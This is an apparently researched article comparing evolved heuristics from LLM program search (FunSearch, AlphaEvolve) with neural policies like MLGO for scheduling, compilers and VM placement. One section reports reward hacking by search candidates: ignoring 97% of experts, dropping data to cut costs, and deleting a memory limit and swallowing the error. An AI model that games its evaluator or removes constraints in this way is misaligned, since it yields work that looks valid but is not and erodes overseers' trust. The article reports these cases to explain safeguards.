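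Herrmann and Pallez call this rule less opaque than c14 but still hard to explain, and they don't count it as interpretable. The limit of 27 isn't written in the code either, but it follows from a few lines of algebra, without experiments. However, it's much easier to look for such a limit after someone has found one in c12 and c14.

The code also contains a misleading comment. The step that adds an extra 0.5 rewards bins with a lot of free space, because the system chooses the bin with the highest score, but the comment describes the step as a way "to penalize large bins." An engineer who trusted the comment would get the effect backward, as would one who trusted the variable names in the Borg formula.

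### A replacement with two settings

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared pattern into a rule of their own, with two settings called *a* and *b*:

1. If any bin would have a gap of *a* or less, use Best Fit among those bins.
2. Otherwise, look for bins with a gap of at least about *b*, and choose among them with First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

For the evenly spread sizes, the best version used First Fit in the second step, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24. It did 0.71% better than c12 on average and 2.71% better than Best Fit. For the Weibull sizes, the best version used Worst Fit, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21. It did 0.12% better than c14, 0.15% better than the EoH rule and 3.39% better than Best Fit.

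This rule beats the evolved rules by only a little, and 0.12% is about one bin in 800. But it is far simpler, and several other pairs of settings did nearly as well, so it doesn't depend on exact settings. Herrmann and Pallez ran all their experiments, including the search for settings, in a few minutes on a laptop.

The settings are also easy to interpret, since both can be based on the smallest item. In their workshop slides, Herrmann and Pallez suggest setting *a* to a third of the smallest item's size and *b* to the smallest size plus one. For sizes from 20 to 100, *a* is about 7 and *b* is 21, the same limits as in c12.

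Herrmann and Pallez also tried other uniform and Weibull distributions, and their rule beat the evolved ones every time. The comparison gives their rule an advantage, because they chose new settings for it for each distribution but left c12, c14 and the EoH rule unchanged. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), which calls c12 FS1 and c14 FSW, had already found that most evolved rules did poorly across 12 varied datasets.

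The replacement keeps c12's main weakness because it also leaves space in bins for items that may never arrive. Herrmann and Pallez warn that it can use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the minimum number of bins, where *c* is the capacity, and give the example of a stream of items smaller than *b*. With *c* = 150 and *b* = 24, very small items fill each bin to 126 before the rule opens another, so it uses 150/126, or about 1.19, times the minimum.

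The true worst case is higher. With those same settings, identical items of size 67 again get a bin each, so the rule uses twice the minimum number of bins, above Best Fit's limit of 1.7 times. An engineer who expected many identical jobs would need to add an exception or choose another rule.

### Readable code and understood code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable," explaining that they are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. All three evolved rules meet that standard, but it is a low one for a production rule. Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter definition, from Kim and colleagues in 2016, under which a method is interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results." They say that c12 was relatively easy to interpret, but that nobody could have predicted from the code of c14 or the EoH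 rule that it would beat Best Fit.

This test combines predicting where the next item will go with predicting how many bins a rule will use over thousands of items. Anyone with a calculator can make the first prediction for all three rules, but the second can be hard even for a simple rule. For example, Best Fit's one-line formula doesn't show that it will usually beat First Fit. Herrmann and Pallez are also reporting their own experience as experts, and they didn't test how well other engineers could predict the rules' results.

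A mathematical proof can provide the second kind of prediction. In *On the Sum-of-Squares Algorithm for Bin Packing*, Csirik, Johnson and colleagues (2002) analyze a human-designed rule that works for any fixed distribution of whole-number sizes. They prove that if the best possible packing's average waste stays bounded as more items arrive, their rule's average waste grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. The c12, c14 and EoH rules have no such guarantee. The result also covers both of FunSearch's tests, since their item sizes are whole numbers, which weakens Herrmann and Pallez's claim that they know of no earlier research on random sizes like these.

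Reading evolved code has sometimes led to new knowledge. One of FunSearch's pure mathematics problems was to build a large collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s under strict rules. Romera-Paredes and colleagues inspected a winning program and began to see a pattern. They then reran the search with a small reward for programs that rarely gave high scores to unusable lists. The new program was longer, but it showed more clearly that the positions in each list fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group made no difference. The team then searched only for collections with this symmetry and improved on its own record.

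c14 didn't offer anything so clear. In July 2025, Herrmann and Pallez were still fairly mild about this, describing the evolved rules in their slides as "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable." By the time of the paper, they had concluded that c14 wasn't interpretable at all, and that the language model had contributed trial-and-error optimization but no new concept.

Yet Herrmann and Pallez found their own rule by studying the evolved ones. They acknowledge that this resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues proposed, in which FunSearch suggests a solution and researchers look for useful features in it. They also concede that knowing that a rule better than Best Fit existed may have helped them find theirs, though they don't regard that hint as real insight.

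They could have taken the same hint from a neural policy that beat Best Fit, and compared its decisions with Worst Fit's as they did for c14. But with c12 they could also read the limits of 7 and 21 in the code, and their replacement is essentially c12 with those two numbers made adjustable. For items like those in these tests, an engineer would now have little reason to install c12 or c14, because the replacement does slightly better and it's clear what each of its settings does.

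## From search result to production rollout

A search produces a function that scored well in an evaluator. Before it makes live decisions, engineers should test it on new cases, review the code, release it gradually and monitor the results. How much can go wrong depends heavily on which decision they hand over to the function and what the surrounding code allows it to do, both of which they choose before the search.

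### Choosing the decision point

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes tests of program search on 11 problems from computer systems research, mostly using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The paper reports that program search works best when the code to change is small and self-contained, as was true of FunSearch. Schedulers, cache managers and load balancers often meet this condition, but a protocol that keeps many machines in agreement doesn't, because its parts depend on one another.

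The evaluator also must reliably show which of two candidates is better and whether both are valid. For a load balancer, it can measure how evenly the candidate spreads the work and check that every request reaches a suitable server. Validity is harder to check for databases. Many rewrite a user's query into a faster form, and no general method can check that the two forms always return the same answer.

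Evaluations must also be fast and cheap. The searches in *Barbarians at the Gate* each cost $20 or less and took between 40 minutes and 12 hours. These figures exclude the hours or days that researchers spent preparing prompts and evaluators.

A weak evaluator can reward a program that doesn't do the job. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), an extended version of the same paper, gives several examples. One task was to spread the parts of a large AI model, called experts, across processors so that the processors had similar loads. One candidate scored well by giving no weight to 97% of the experts, so the researchers then required at least one copy of each expert. In another task, a program had to send data between cloud regions cheaply, and one candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

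Most of these evaluators were simulators, which are fast but leave out some of what happens in a real system. *AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran its candidates on real processors instead. The system, AI-Propeller, decides the order of a compiled program's blocks in memory. Processors keep recently used instructions in a small, fast store called a cache and stall when the next block isn't there. AlphaEvolve proposed changes to the layout rule, and a second tool, Vizier, tuned the numbers in it.

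Good layouts differ in speed by only a percent or so, and ordinary variation between runs can hide that. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues therefore locked the processors at 75% of their top speed, switched off features that make timings vary, and ran each candidate 10 times. This reduced the variation to between 0.02% and 0.04%. The search ran 1,200 trials in 2.7 days, or about one every three minutes.

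Engineers can also combine the two approaches by using a rough cost model to discard weak candidates, testing the rest in a detailed simulator, and running only the best on the real system. Cheng and colleagues recommend this, and AlphaEvolve supports a similar sequence of increasingly hard tests.

### Outer checks and correctness by construction

Borg's outer checks remove unsuitable machines before the evolved function ranks the rest. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction" because a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't produce an invalid placement.

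AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic has similar protection. Training Google's Gemini models involves multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. A program on the chip, called a kernel, does this by cutting the matrices into tiles and working through them. With small tiles, the chip spends too much time moving data, while large ones may not fit in its fast memory. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, so the kernel needs a heuristic to choose it.

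Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve that heuristic, timing candidates on real chips. The heuristic doesn't alter the multiplication, so a poor tile size gives the same answer more slowly. The last digits might differ, because computers round as they add and the tile size can change the order of the additions. A tile too large for the memory could also stop the kernel from running, so the surrounding code needs to check for that.

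Compaction in the Spanner database is another decision of this type. Databases with Spanner's kind of storage write new data to new files and later merge those files, which rewrites the same data. Write amplification is the ratio of all data written to the data users asked to write. Google reports a 20% reduction in this ratio. If the database had been writing 10 GB for every 1 GB users wrote, the reduction would lower the ratio from 10 to 8.

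A compaction heuristic typically chooses which files to merge and when, while other code does the merging, so a poor choice wastes work but doesn't lose data. It can also slow reads or take up more space, because merging less often leaves more files to search and more outdated data in storage. In their 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues give no figures for read speed or space use, so it's unclear whether achieving the 20% made either worse.

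The warehouse operator FM Logistic put its rules in the evaluator instead. At its site in Poland, workers on electric trucks collect cartons from more than 17,700 locations. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes how the company gave AlphaEvolve its existing routing program and scored candidates by the average distance traveled per pick. Candidates lost points for overloading a truck, missing an order, assigning the same box twice, serving newer orders before older ones, or taking too long to compute a route.

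A penalty is weaker than an outer check, which runs on every decision. The penalty steers the search away from programs that break a rule on the test tours, but the winning program could still break that rule on a tour unlike those. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria don't mention an outer check, though the company's other software may well prevent trucks from being overloaded.

Outer checks also need to be in code that the search can't edit. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a task with a limit on processor memory, in which the language model could rewrite the whole file. One candidate deleted the limit, caught the resulting error, and kept running. The researchers recommend starting by letting the model edit only a marked section, so that limits outside it stay in place.

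Even good outer checks usually test one decision at a time, so a series of valid placements could still leave no machine with room for a large job. An evolved function could also crash, run too long or return something that isn't a number, so the surrounding code should enforce a time limit and fall back on an older rule if the function fails.

Correctness by construction is no reason to prefer evolved code to a neural policy, because a neural policy can have it too. If a network scored the machines, Borg could still remove the invalid ones first. Compilers already do something similar. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a talk about evolving compiler rules, reports that Google deployed neural networks for two compiler decisions in products including Android apps and Chrome on phones. The networks help decide which functions to copy into their callers and which values to keep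 in the processor's fastest storage. A poor choice can make a program larger or slower, but the compiler still has to preserve its meaning.

It also doesn't cover evolved code that carries out the calculation itself. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to edit the compiler-generated code for attention, a central calculation in language models, and made the attention kernel 32% faster. They compared every candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, a proof that a function that only ranks machines doesn't need.

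### Testing on cases the search didn't use

The engineer tests the winning heuristic on held-out cases to check for overfitting. If most of the gain disappears, the engineer can repeat the search with more varied cases.

Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half of them to search for a tiling heuristic and the other half to test it. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with this heuristic than with the experts' heuristic, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures suggest that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the 23% covers only the test shapes or all of them.

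Splitting one collection in half also tests a rule only on the kinds of shapes people were already using, and a new model could use different ones. Google tested the Borg function on newer workloads, which is closer to how a rule is used after release.

*Barbarians at the Gate* includes a less strict test. Cloud companies sell spare machines cheaply but can take them back at any time. The evolved rule decides when to use one and when to pay full price so that a job meets its deadline. It saved an average of 7% more than the best published rule. The search used 30% of the availability records, but the 7% figure covers the full set, apparently including that 30%, so it may be slightly too high. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran the search with only one pattern of availability, and the resulting rule did worse on others.

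AI-Propeller shows that the benefit of an evolved rule can disappear on a new workload. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues evolved a layout rule on 100 modules of Clang, a widely used compiler. The full program of about 3,000 modules ran 1.6% faster with this rule than with the best existing rule for ordering blocks within functions. The evolved rule also worked well on two public database programs, LevelDB and Redis, but made no difference on Google Search.

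The researchers then retuned the rule for Search. The Clang version could split sequences of up to 213 blocks to insert others, while the limit in the Search version was 53. With the new settings, Search ran 0.23% faster than it did with the layout rule Google was already using. A team that had tested only on Clang, LevelDB and Redis would have wrongly expected the earlier settings to speed up Search.

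FM Logistic evaluated its candidates on 60 tours, about an hour of work. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria call these tours representative but don't mention a separate test. An hour of data can't show how a candidate performs both on a quiet Monday and in the week before Christmas.

### Code review

A reviewer examines the new code and its test results and decides whether to accept it. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius leave this review out of their four steps for AlphaEvolve's customers, which go straight from the search to deployment. A customer who followed only those steps would rely entirely on the evaluator to judge the code. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. JetBrains, a customer that makes programming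 tools, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

The best public data on this step comes from a system that doesn't evolve heuristics. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google searches its code for known inefficiencies, such as unnecessary data copying, and has a language model fix them. Each fix should leave the program's results unchanged. By the time Lin and colleagues presented the system at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026, more than 6,400 of its changes had entered production, averaging about four lines each. Google estimates the savings at several hundred thousand processor cores.

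ECO first runs every test that a change could affect. If the change passes, a language model checks it against a list of common mistakes. A person who owns the code then reviews it, as Google requires for every change, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Here is what happened to three types of change:

| Type of change | Stopped by automated checks | Rejected by reviewers | Submitted to production and kept |
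|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unnecessary copies | 16% | 36% | 47% |
| Removing repeated lookups in a table | 37% | 47% | 15% |
| Reserving memory for a list in advance | 20% | 23% | 57% |

Reviewers rejected about three in four of the lookup changes that passed the automated checks. These changes often restructured larger pieces of code, and the language model sometimes altered how the code behaved in unusual cases. A rejection doesn't always mean the code was wrong, because some reviewers thought a change wouldn't speed anything up and others preferred the existing style.

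Reviewers also made mistakes. One rejected a change that reserved room for two items, although a later line in the same code confirmed that there would be exactly two. Another replaced a correct fix with one that sharply increased processor use, and Google had to undo the replacement.

Ordinary tests can check much of an ECO change, because the new code should do the same thing as the old code, only faster. Tests that expect the old choices can't check an evolved scoring function, because it is supposed to make different ones. A reviewer can check that the function handles a request for zero CPUs, but has to rely mostly on the evaluator's results to judge whether it ranks machines well. ECO's record therefore shows that Google can review thousands of small machine-written changes, but it is weak evidence of how well reviewers can judge an evolved heuristic.

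### Release, measurement and rollback

In a staged rollout, engineers first turn on the new rule for a small part of the system. They compare that part with the rest and expand the rollout if the rule still performs well. The comparison can mislead them if the two parts do different work, or if the gain is smaller than the normal variation between days.

Services at Google usually adopt new code gradually and on different schedules, which Lin and colleagues use to measure the effects of ECO's changes. A profiler regularly samples running programs across the company, and the team checks whether performance shifts as more programs adopt a change. Alerts cover the functions where speed matters most, and other tools automatically roll back changes that cause problems.

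Less than 0.5% of ECO's submitted changes needed a rollback. Reviewers and tests had already removed many bad changes, and a four-line fix seldom does much damage. The figure also includes only detected problems, so a change that made a program 0.01% slower would probably not be rolled back.

A scheduling rule is harder to test on a small scale. Borg chooses among all the machines in a group, so engineers can't simply turn on a new ranking for 1% of them. They could use it for 1% of the jobs, but the old rule would still place the other 99% and largely determine how much capacity went to waste, so a proper trial would need a whole group. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether Google released the evolved function in stages. The tiling heuristic is much easier to test, because engineers can run the same multiplication with the old and new tile sizes and compare the times.

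Rolling back is easy if the old function is still in the code, since both versions take the same inputs and return a score. Undoing the effects can take longer, because jobs that a bad rule has placed may stay where they are until they finish, and a database may have to merge badly organized files again. A bad tile size, however, does no further harm once the old heuristic is back.

### Which evolved rules are in use

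Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across Google's computing systems over the previous year. This general statement doesn't show which rules are live, so the table relies on the sources' descriptions of each one. It also includes FunSearch's bin-packing rules for comparison.

| Evolved rule | Reported gain | Status according to the source |
|---|---|---|
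| Borg's scheduling function | 0.7% of fleet resources recovered | Deployed, with measurements after release |
| Tile sizes for a Gemini kernel | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time | Deployed |
| FM Logistic's warehouse routes | 10.4% better routing | Pilot running in production |
| Spanner's compaction rules | 20% less write amplification | Deployment implied but not stated |
| AI-Propeller's code layout | 1.6% on Clang, 0.23% on Search | Tested on real hardware |
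| Rule for cheap cloud machines | 7% more savings | Tested in a simulator |
| FunSearch's c12 and c14 | Fewer bins than Best Fit on simulated items | Suggested for industrial use |

The Spanner entry is uncertain because of Google's wording. Novikov and colleagues suggest in their 2026 review that the new rules are live, but they give no release date and don't say whether the 20% figure was measured on live databases or in a test.

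Klimowicz and Nawalgaria write that FM Logistic's pilot is now running in production, but they don't say whether the 10.4% gain was measured on the 60 tours or on the warehouse floor. They also report a saving of more than 15,000 kilometers a year "at full operational scale," which sounds like a projection.

People who built or use the rules reported every gain in the table. InfoQ notes that Google's July 2026 announcement also had no independent benchmarks. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on Borg, Spanner or Gemini because they don't have access to those systems. AI-Propeller's results on Clang, LevelDB and Redis would be easier to check, since all three programs are public and Mamatha Ananda and colleagues published the settings they used for Clang.

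## What it takes to run a neural policy in production

Google chose a formula over a neural network for placing jobs in its data centers, but its compiler engineers chose neural networks. By July 2022 they had replaced two hand-written rules in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, with networks that run in production. They also published the design, the training code and notes on each release, so outsiders can see how much work a neural policy takes.

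### The decision MLGO took over

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework for putting trained networks into LLVM. Its first application was inlining, which means copying a function's body into its callers. Copying can make a program smaller. Suppose a function multiplies a width by a height, and one caller uses it with 3 and 4. After copying the body, the compiler can replace the calculation with 12 and, if nothing else calls the function, delete the original. But copying a long function into 50 callers usually makes the program much larger. Each choice also changes the size of the caller, which affects later choices.

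LLVM's hand-written rule estimates the cost of the copied code and compares it with a threshold that depends on factors such as how often the call runs. Engineers had tuned this rule for years, and Qian and Trofin (2022), in *MLGO*, write that it had become increasingly difficult to improve. Each program property added to such a rule gives people more code to maintain. A network can combine many properties without that burden, so Trofin and colleagues gave up on making the policy understandable to people. Google's scheduling team later made its own choice for the opposite reason, to keep its policy understandable.

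The first network was modest, though. It used 11 numbers, roughly the information that the old rule already had:

| What the numbers describe | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The calling function | Blocks of code, blocks that run only under some condition, number of users |
| The called function | The same three |
| The call itself | Position in the chain of calls, cost estimate, number of constant arguments |
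| The whole file | Number of functions, number of calls between them |

The network never receives the code itself. Trofin and colleagues considered giving it the full map of which functions call which, but processing that map at every decision might have been too slow. *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* later proposed also giving the network lists of numbers that summarize the code's content. In early tests on internal programs, this cut code size by up to another 3.8%, which supports the argument that networks can use extra inputs.

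MLGO also has checks outside the network. If a programmer marks a function as never to be inlined, LLVM follows that instruction without consulting the network. LLVM also limits how much a file's instruction count can grow, because bad inlining decisions could produce code that is correct but so large that it slows the rest of the compilation.

### Two ways to train the network

Nobody knows the right decision for each call, so MLGO learns by trial and error. Trofin and colleagues started with size rather than speed because size is easy to measure and doesn't vary between runs. But the final size is available only after many decisions, and it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

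To save time, the engineers first trained the network to imitate LLVM's old rule. They then tried two methods of improving it. In the policy gradient method, the network gives each option a probability and the compiler picks between them at random. When it finishes a file, the training program compares the result with the old rule's and adjusts the network's weights:

change in weights = *α* × average of [(*R* − *B*) × Σ ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)]

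Here *R* is the size reduction the network achieved, *B* is the reduction from the old rule, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave choice *a* for inputs *s*. ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to make that choice more likely, and *α* sets how far to move them. If the old rule saves 100 KB on a file and the network saves 104 KB, every choice in that run becomes slightly more likely, including the bad ones. Over many runs, the bad choices occur more often in runs with poor results, so they become less likely. MLGO uses a refinement of this method called PPO.

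Evolution strategies, the other method, ignores individual choices. The training program makes many copies of the network, adds a little random noise to the weights of each, and compiles files with all of them:

change in weights = *α*/(*nσ*) × Σ *F*(*θ* + *σε*) × *ε*

*F* is the size reduction from a copy whose weights are *θ* plus noise *ε*, *σ* sets the amount of noise, and *n* is the number of copies. The weights move toward the noise that gave smaller programs. Despite its name, this method produces a network and not an evolved heuristic. It's simpler than policy gradient because nobody has to log the choices, but it needs far more computing:

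| Method | Hidden layers | Size reduction | Parallel jobs | Training time | Job-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 40 and 20 units | 4.95% | 100 | 12 hours | 1,200 |
| Evolution strategies | 40 and 20 units | 3.74% | 488 | 60 hours | about 29,000 |
| Evolution strategies | Four of 20 units | 5.94% | 488 | 150 hours | about 73,000 |

The engineers measured these reductions against LLVM's strongest setting for small code, on the same search application they had used for training. The best result came from the deeper network, which also trained the longest, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers helped.

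### Results and releases

The networks also worked on programs outside the training set, where Qian and Trofin report reductions of 3% to 7%. Trofin and colleagues tested the networks again after four months in which engineers kept changing both the test programs and the compiler. The benefit shrank somewhat but remained worthwhile. From the start, they had wanted the networks to keep working without frequent retraining, which they thought would put people off using the system.

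Fuchsia, a Google operating system, was the first project to use MLGO, which shrank its C++ code by 6.3%. Google also used MLGO for register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Large data center applications could then handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and the gain lasted for months.

Chrome's results were more mixed. Chromium's *experiment*, a note attached to a code change, reports that switching off the inlining network in builds for high-end Android phones made the browser about 2% faster on a standard test. This is unsurprising, because the engineers had trained the network to make code small. As a compromise in 2025, Chrome used the network only for code that rarely runs, according to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference. An evolved rule selected for small code could have slowed Chrome in the same way.

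The LLVM build uses a tool from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, to convert the trained network into ordinary machine code. The network becomes part of the compiler, so people who use the compiler don't need to install or train anything. The network added 115 KB, or 0.08%, to the size of Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler.

Google gives its networks version numbers, much like other software. According to Google's *Infrastructure for MLGO*, the first number changes when a new network requires a compiler change, and the second changes when engineers can swap networks without changing the compiler. Google's *Releases* lists four inlining networks. Version 1.0 added inputs and a hidden layer, so it didn't work with earlier compilers. Google trained version 1.1 on about half the C++ files in its main code repository. It trained version 1.2 to imitate a mixture of the previous network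 and a simple built-in policy, and this version cut the size of some cloud software by another 0.7%.

LLVM's *Machine Learning - Guided Optimization* explains how the compiler can add an input without breaking older networks. The compiler computes the new input, and the older networks ignore it. To remove an input, engineers must first train a network that doesn't use it. With a formula, they would delete a term and test the result.

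### Readable rules that use a prediction

A system can combine a network with a readable rule. Microsoft, Google and Alibaba all use trained models to help place virtual machines (VMs), the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Each company's model predicts how long a VM will run, and a rule uses that prediction to choose a physical machine.

Lifetimes matter because one long-running VM can keep a machine occupied. If nine VMs on a machine finish within an hour but the tenth runs for a month, the machine can't take a very large VM until the month is over. Google also wants empty machines to save power or to install updates without moving customers' work.

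*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Google added to Borg. For each candidate machine, Borg estimates how much longer the new VM will run than all the VMs already there, and assigns a penalty based on which bracket the difference falls in. For example, if the last VM on a machine is expected to finish in 5 hours and the new one in 6 hours and 10 minutes, the difference is 70 minutes. This falls in the bracket from 60 to 90 minutes, which has a penalty of 2 points. If the new VM is expected to finish before the last existing one, the penalty is zero.

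Borg uses this cost only to break ties between machines on more important goals, and it breaks any remaining ties with its packing score. A wrong prediction can therefore waste space but can't override those goals. An engineer who wonders why a VM went to a particular machine can look up the two predicted finishing times, but finding out why the model predicted them is harder.

The model also updates its predictions as a VM runs. For one group of VMs, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days, because most finish quickly. If one is still running after a day, its predicted remaining lifetime is four days, and after a week it is ten.

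The model here is a set of 2,000 small decision trees whose outputs add up to a prediction. It is neither a neural network nor a neural policy. Ling and colleagues tried neural networks, but the trees were more accurate. Google also required a model people could interpret and explain. The team began with a lookup table, which was easy to explain but not accurate enough. They considered the trees a good compromise, although nobody could follow 2,000 of them by hand.

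The system has run since early 2024 for one family of VMs, where it increased the share of empty machines by 4 percentage points. In one group of machines, it also reduced stranded CPU by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%, with wide margins of error. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's function, which is an average for Google's whole fleet, and it's unclear whether any machines use both. Ling and colleagues also designed a more ambitious scheduler, LAVA, but tested it only in simulation, where it did slightly better than the deployed version.

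Microsoft had more trouble with wrong predictions. Ling and colleagues explain that its most efficient method predicted a VM's lifetime once and never revised it, so errors accumulated. If a model mistakes 1% of long-running VMs for short ones, a machine that has received 70 VMs predicted to be short can have a more than 50% chance of holding a long-running one. Microsoft deployed a method that saved less at its best but tolerated errors better.

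Alibaba's system had been running for over seven months when *DVLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described it in July 2026. Trained classifiers put each VM into one of six lifetime classes, from under an hour (class 1) to over a year (class 6). A machine's class depends on the average class of its VMs, weighted by the processor cores they use. The score is 1 if the VM and machine are in the same class. If their classes differ by *d*, the score is (6 − *d*)/6, with a penalty if the VM's class is higher.

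Placing a class 5 VM, which is expected to last between a month and a year, on a class 3 machine has a basic score of 4/6, or 0.67, but the penalty for VMs expected to last more than a month multiplies this by 0.2, giving 0.13. Placing a class 3 VM on a class 5 machine still scores 0.67. The rule therefore discourages putting long-lived VMs on machines that would otherwise soon be empty. After the full rollout, the share of machines on which long-lived VMs used less than half the cores fell from 25.3% to 21.3%.

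The readable part of a mixed design can be the weak part. Zhang and colleagues applied the brackets from Google's deployed rule to Alibaba's VMs, and in 85% of clusters nearly all the VMs fell into a single bracket. In those clusters the rule could barely distinguish between VMs, however accurate the predictions were. The test may be unfair to Google's rule, because Google uses the brackets to sort the difference between two finishing times, while Zhang and colleagues used them to sort lifetimes.

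### Evolved code that improves a network

AlphaEvolve's work on electricity grids combines code and networks in another way. Grid operators have to choose how much each power station generates, keeping costs low without overloading any lines, a problem called AC optimal power flow. Google had trained a graph neural network, which is suited to data about connected points, to propose answers quickly. A proposal is feasible if it satisfies the grid's physical limits.

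The rise from 14% to over 88% mentioned earlier was in the share of feasible answers, and it greatly reduced the need for resource-intensive further processing. Novikov and colleagues don't say which code AlphaEvolve changed or whether a grid operator uses the network. They report a similar gain for DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. AlphaEvolve's changes to it led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

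In both cases, an engineer may be able to read the evolved code, but that doesn't make the network's decisions easier to explain, and the operator still has to pay to run the network.

### Running costs

A trained model is reliable only if the live system computes its inputs the way the training system did. If the training data gave memory in gigabytes and the live system used megabytes, the model would still return an answer, but probably a bad one. LLVM reduces this risk by using the same interface for training and live decisions, and by logging the exact numbers the network receives. Evolved functions also need correct inputs, but Borg's has only four, while MLGO's network has 11. Computing inputs also takes time. On one large file, MLGO made the inlining step 10% slower, mostly because of this work, and added about 1% to total compilation time.

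MLGO's network is small enough to run on the same processor as the compiler, so it doesn't need specialized hardware. It needs over a thousand multiplications per decision, while Borg's evolved function needs eight arithmetic operations per machine. Neither takes long on a modern processor.

Where a model runs can affect prediction time much more than the computation itself does. Google built its VM model into Borg, and a typical prediction takes 9 microseconds. Microsoft ran its models on separate servers, which made a typical prediction take about 7 milliseconds, 780 times as long. That is fast enough to place one VM, but updating 100 predictions one after another would take 0.7 seconds, compared with under a millisecond in Borg. Alibaba also uses separate servers, but avoids most of the delay by storing recent predictions, which it can reuse for over 90% of requests.

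Building LLVM with a neural network inside it requires a particular version of TensorFlow, according to LLVM's instructions. This requirement comes from the tools rather than from neural networks in general. LLVM's developers are replacing TensorFlow's converter with one that turns the network into C++ code, and the build settings in an August 2026 patch include an option for it.

That change would turn the network into source code, like an evolved heuristic, but it still wouldn't be a readable rule. In *mlgo AOT*, mtrofin notes that the generated C++ currently contains the weights as numbers, and suggests moving them to a separate file. This would make the code much shorter and let engineers load new weights without rebuilding the compiler.

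Separate servers can create a more serious, circular dependency. Google's servers would have run on Borg, which would have depended on them to place VMs. Google avoided this by building the model into Borg.

**Reproducible builds.** Programmers expect a compiler to turn the same code into the same program every time, partly so that they can reuse earlier builds. A network can meet this requirement if its weights stay fixed. MLGO never trains while people are using the compiler, and engineers have to remove the random choices used in training before they release a network. However, LLVM has a setting that downloads the newest compatible network when someone builds the compiler, so two teams that build the same version a month apart could get different networks unless they specify which one to use.

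**Retraining.** Version 1.1 of the inlining network took more than three days to train on nearly a thousand virtual machines, or roughly 70,000 machine-hours. Google could justify that much computing because it had an enormous amount of code to use the network on, but a small company probably couldn't. Other models take much less computing to train. Alibaba retrains one model weekly and five more daily, which takes about 570 core-hours a week in total. That's very little for a company with hundreds of thousands of machines. Google's VM model needs retraining about once a month. Evolved rules can go out of date too, but with a trained model, someone also has to keep the training data and software working between updates.

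Ling and colleagues built dashboards that show how much memory the model uses, how much time it adds, and how often its prediction decides where a VM goes. In an early deployment, these tools helped them find a bug that made Borg call the model incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues also track the accuracy of their predictions. An evolved scoring function that makes no predictions doesn't need this check, though engineers still have to watch its results.

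Alibaba also needs a backup in case its prediction servers fail. If they do, the scheduler looks for a stored profile that matches the customer's request. These profiles are 75% as accurate as the main model. If no profile matches, the scheduler defaults to a lifetime of between a month and a year, because mistaking a long-lived VM for a short-lived one does more harm than the reverse. The servers had not failed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. Google doesn't need a backup for prediction-server failures because its model is part of Borg.

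**Engineering time.** Google's VM project started in 2020 and soon had early versions of the model working in simulation, but the system didn't enter production until early 2024. Ling and colleagues write that they spent most of the time in between getting it ready for production. Some of that work was specific to Borg, such as deciding where the model should run and how to release it. Google chose to treat the model like any other code change, testing and releasing it together with the scheduler, and another team could save time by doing the same.

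## Evolved code and neural networks compared on the same decisions

Most claims that readable code performs as well as a neural network don't include figures for the network. An exception is inlining, the compiler decision that MLGO uses a network to make. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and Cornell University published a full account of Magellan, which uses AlphaEvolve to write compiler rules in C++. They compiled the same programs with an evolved rule and with Google's production network, then compared the sizes of the compiled programs.

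### Two versions of the search

Both versions started from a rule that never inlines anything. In the first, the evolved code replaced the network inside LLVM. It received the same 38 inputs, such as how many places use a function, and returned yes or no.

In the second version, the evolved code received only the call in question, but it could use LLVM's interfaces to look up almost anything about the surrounding program, such as whether the call is inside a loop or whether the called function writes to memory. The language model had to work out which facts were worth looking up.

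In both versions, the compiler runs its own checks before the evolved code, as it does before the network. *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor (PR #166386)*, a patch that Chen (2025) posted to LLVM's mailing list, shows that the compiler follows the programmer's instructions, doesn't copy a function into itself, and doesn't copy functions that it can't copy safely. The evolved code decides only the remaining calls.

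To score a candidate rule, Magellan rebuilt the compiler with it, compiled one of Google's search applications, and measured the finished program's size. After a day and a half, the application was 4.27% smaller with the rule based on the network's inputs than with LLVM's hand-written rule. It was 5.23% smaller with the rule written from scratch.

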